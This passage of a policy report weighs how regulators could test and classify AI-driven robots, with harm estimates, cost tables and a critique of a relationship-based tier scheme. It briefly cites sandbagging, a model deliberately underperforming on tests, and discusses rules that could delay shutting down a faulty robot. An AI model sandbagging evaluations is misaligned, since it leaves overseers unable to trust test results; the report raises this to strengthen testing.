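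A regulator needs two separate tests for each ability. The first establishes whether a kitchen robot, for example, can carry a full pan. If it can, the second measures how safely it does so near people. Developers' thresholds focus on the first question because developers treat the ability to build a weapon as bad in itself, but people will buy a kitchen robot because it can carry a pan.

Anterola and colleagues propose a formula for comparing cyber risks that also works here. Expected harm is the number of attempts a year, times the probability that an attempt causes harm, times the harm each time. Suppose 10,000 robots each carry a hot pan 1,000 times a year, and one carry in a million scalds someone:

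10,000 × 1,000 × 0.000001 = 10 scalds a year

The one-in-a-million rate is hard to establish. A tester who watches 30,000 carries without an accident has shown only that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would allow 1,000 scalds a year. The regulator could therefore limit sales to 100 robots at first. At the same worst-case rate, those robots would cause at most 10 scalds a year, and their 100,000 carries would provide more evidence than the original test. Anterola and colleagues similarly adjust for exposure by multiplying the expected harm by a factor that depends on how widely a developer releases its model.

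Regulators also need to define the test conditions. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies often don't specify whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert user. For robots, the conditions would include the gripper, the room and the instructions. The same paper warns that comparing each new model with existing ones can gradually make a dangerous level of capability seem normal. A robot that spills slightly less than last year's model may still spill far more than a person, so a human baseline, like those used for driverless cars, would be safer.

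A robot that fails a test of an ability may still have that ability. In the LIBERO experiments, moving a camera was enough to make a capable model fail. OpenAI also studies *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Before concluding that a robot can't use a knife, testers should therefore switch on every locked feature and try several grippers, camera positions and instruction wordings, perhaps with extra training. To show that it uses a knife safely, they need many successes under conditions that the maker did not choose.

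Robots have an advantage over AI models in outside testing because Europe already has notified bodies for machinery. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models above its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for robots that use AI, but notified bodies would still have to learn how to test learned policies.

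The policies for AI models are also a guide to when robots should be retested. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A robot should be retested when it gets a new gripper or new software, because either can add an ability.

### A two-stage rule

Koessler and colleagues propose an easily applied filter followed by a capability test. Regulators can adapt this approach to robots by filtering on physical properties instead of compute. They would first exempt machines too weak to injure anyone, and testers would then grade the capabilities of the rest.

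The screen could start from the Class I limits for industrial robots, measured at the hardware's maximum capability. Those limits don't account for the tool or the load, so the screen would also have to exclude machines that can hold anything sharp, hot or poisonous, and machines that could fall on someone. As with Class I, updating a robot's software would not change its result.

The second stage might have three grades. Makers could assess a robot themselves if they can list its actions, or if a conventional safety layer covers every dangerous ability found in the tests. A robot with a dangerous ability that the layer doesn't cover would need an independent test, and the maker could sell it only for the settings tested. If there was still too little evidence, the regulator would permit only a small trial fleet.

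| Machine | Physical screen | Capability tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arm that sorts plastic caps with a fixed suction cup | Exempt | None | Ordinary product law |
| Strong welding arm with scripted paths behind a fence | Not exempt | Short, since its actions can be listed | Maker's own assessment |
| Weak arm that plans its own actions in a kitchen | Not exempt, because it can hold a hot pan | Carrying liquids, using blades | Outside test |
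| Humanoid that plans its own actions in homes | Not exempt | The same, plus falls and stairs | Small trial fleet at first |

The invented market from the beginning of this report gives a rough idea of the cost. After the updates, 80 of its 1,000 models were dangerous, and the weight limit required tests of 240 models, 40 of them dangerous. Suppose the physical screen exempts 500 models, 10 of them dangerous, and that a test still costs €20,000 but now catches only 90% of the dangerous models tested.

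| | Models tested | Cost | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit | 240 | €4.8 million | 36 | 44 |
| Two-stage rule | 500 | €10 million | 63 | 17 |

The two-stage rule finds 27 more dangerous models for an extra €5.2 million, or about €193,000 each. This is worthwhile if a dangerous model typically causes more damage than that.

Makers may have to keep paying for tests after the first one. If all 500 makers released monthly updates and had to repeat the full test each time, they would pay €120 million a year in total. Large companies could absorb this more easily than start-ups. A regulator could require a short check for most updates and a full test only for those that add a dangerous ability. At €1,000 a check, the annual cost would be €6 million plus the cost of the full tests. However, a short check may miss a new ability that the maker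 did not notice or mention.

Makers could also game the rule by tuning robots to the test kitchen or unlocking abilities after sale. Testers can keep their test scenes secret and require access to locked features, and the law can treat a robot with a newly unlocked feature as a new product. These measures would make gaming harder, but a maker could still train its robot on hundreds of kitchens that resemble the secret ones. That might be welcome, since training on enough different kitchens should make the robot safer in real ones.

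The most serious objection is that weak machines can do harm, for example by handing a child the wrong pills. To address this, the screen does not exempt machines that can hold dangerous things, but almost any gripper can hold a pill, so only machines with very specialised tools would be exempt. The screen could instead exempt weak machines with ordinary grippers as long as they don't plan their own actions. That would keep the exemption useful, but a software update could then end a machine's exemption, and the screen would lose the stability that made it attractive.

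Some harms don't involve injury. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can collect data where a fixed camera can't, and that people may believe false information from a robot they trust. The simplest response is to limit the exemption to injury tests. Privacy and security rules can have their own triggers, such as the sensor and network link in the FCC's definition.

### Classification by relationships

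*Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) proposes classifying robots and AI agents mainly by their place in people's lives. Each system is scored as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computation, physical action, social relationships and independent thinking. The pattern of scores determines which of three tiers the system belongs to.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples | Proposed treatment |
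|---|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | Strong in one or two dimensions, minimal social role | Industrial arms, diagnostic software | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | At least moderate in three dimensions, including social | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care towards the people who rely on them |
| CPST-Integrated Agents | Deep in all four, with long-term goals | Possible future robotic partners | A limited form of legal personhood |

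CPST stands for cyber, physical, social and thinking. Ning and Ding give the social score priority because they consider it the best guide to the duties a system's makers and operators should have.

This order is almost the reverse of a ranking by risk of physical injury. A robot arm that can crush a worker is in the lowest tier, while a talking robot pet too soft to injure anyone may be in the middle tier. Ning and Ding would keep safety rules for the arm and add their tiers to machinery law to cover other harms, such as the distress of an elderly person when the manufacturer switches off their companion robot.

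They would also reassess a robot after major updates, after a period such as 12 months, and when users report that their relationship with it has changed, rather than classify it only once, at the point of sale. A cleaning robot can become its owner's main companion without any change to its hardware or software, and no laboratory test could detect this.

It also makes the scheme difficult to apply. Two identical robots could belong to different tiers if only one of their owners is lonely, so the manufacturer could not know its duties before sale. The assessment would rely partly on questionnaires about how people perceive the robot, and answers may vary between cultures. Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated the combined scores and that the boundaries between tiers need more precise definitions. They also expect makers to tone down a robot's obvious social cues to stay in a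 lower tier while keeping users just as attached.

The proposed rights could also delay urgent shutdowns. Systems in the middle tier would have some protection against "arbitrary deactivation", which Ning and Ding justify by the interests of the people who depend on the robot. A dangerous defect would presumably not count as an arbitrary reason, but a regulator sometimes has to act before it understands a fault, as California's DMV did with Waymo's cars on freeways. If a company or owner could first dispute whether a shutdown was arbitrary, a robot that had started giving people the wrong pills might stay in use longer. Requiring manufacturers to keep supporting companion robots, or to give notice before withdrawing them, would protect lonely owners with less risk of delaying a necessary shutdown.
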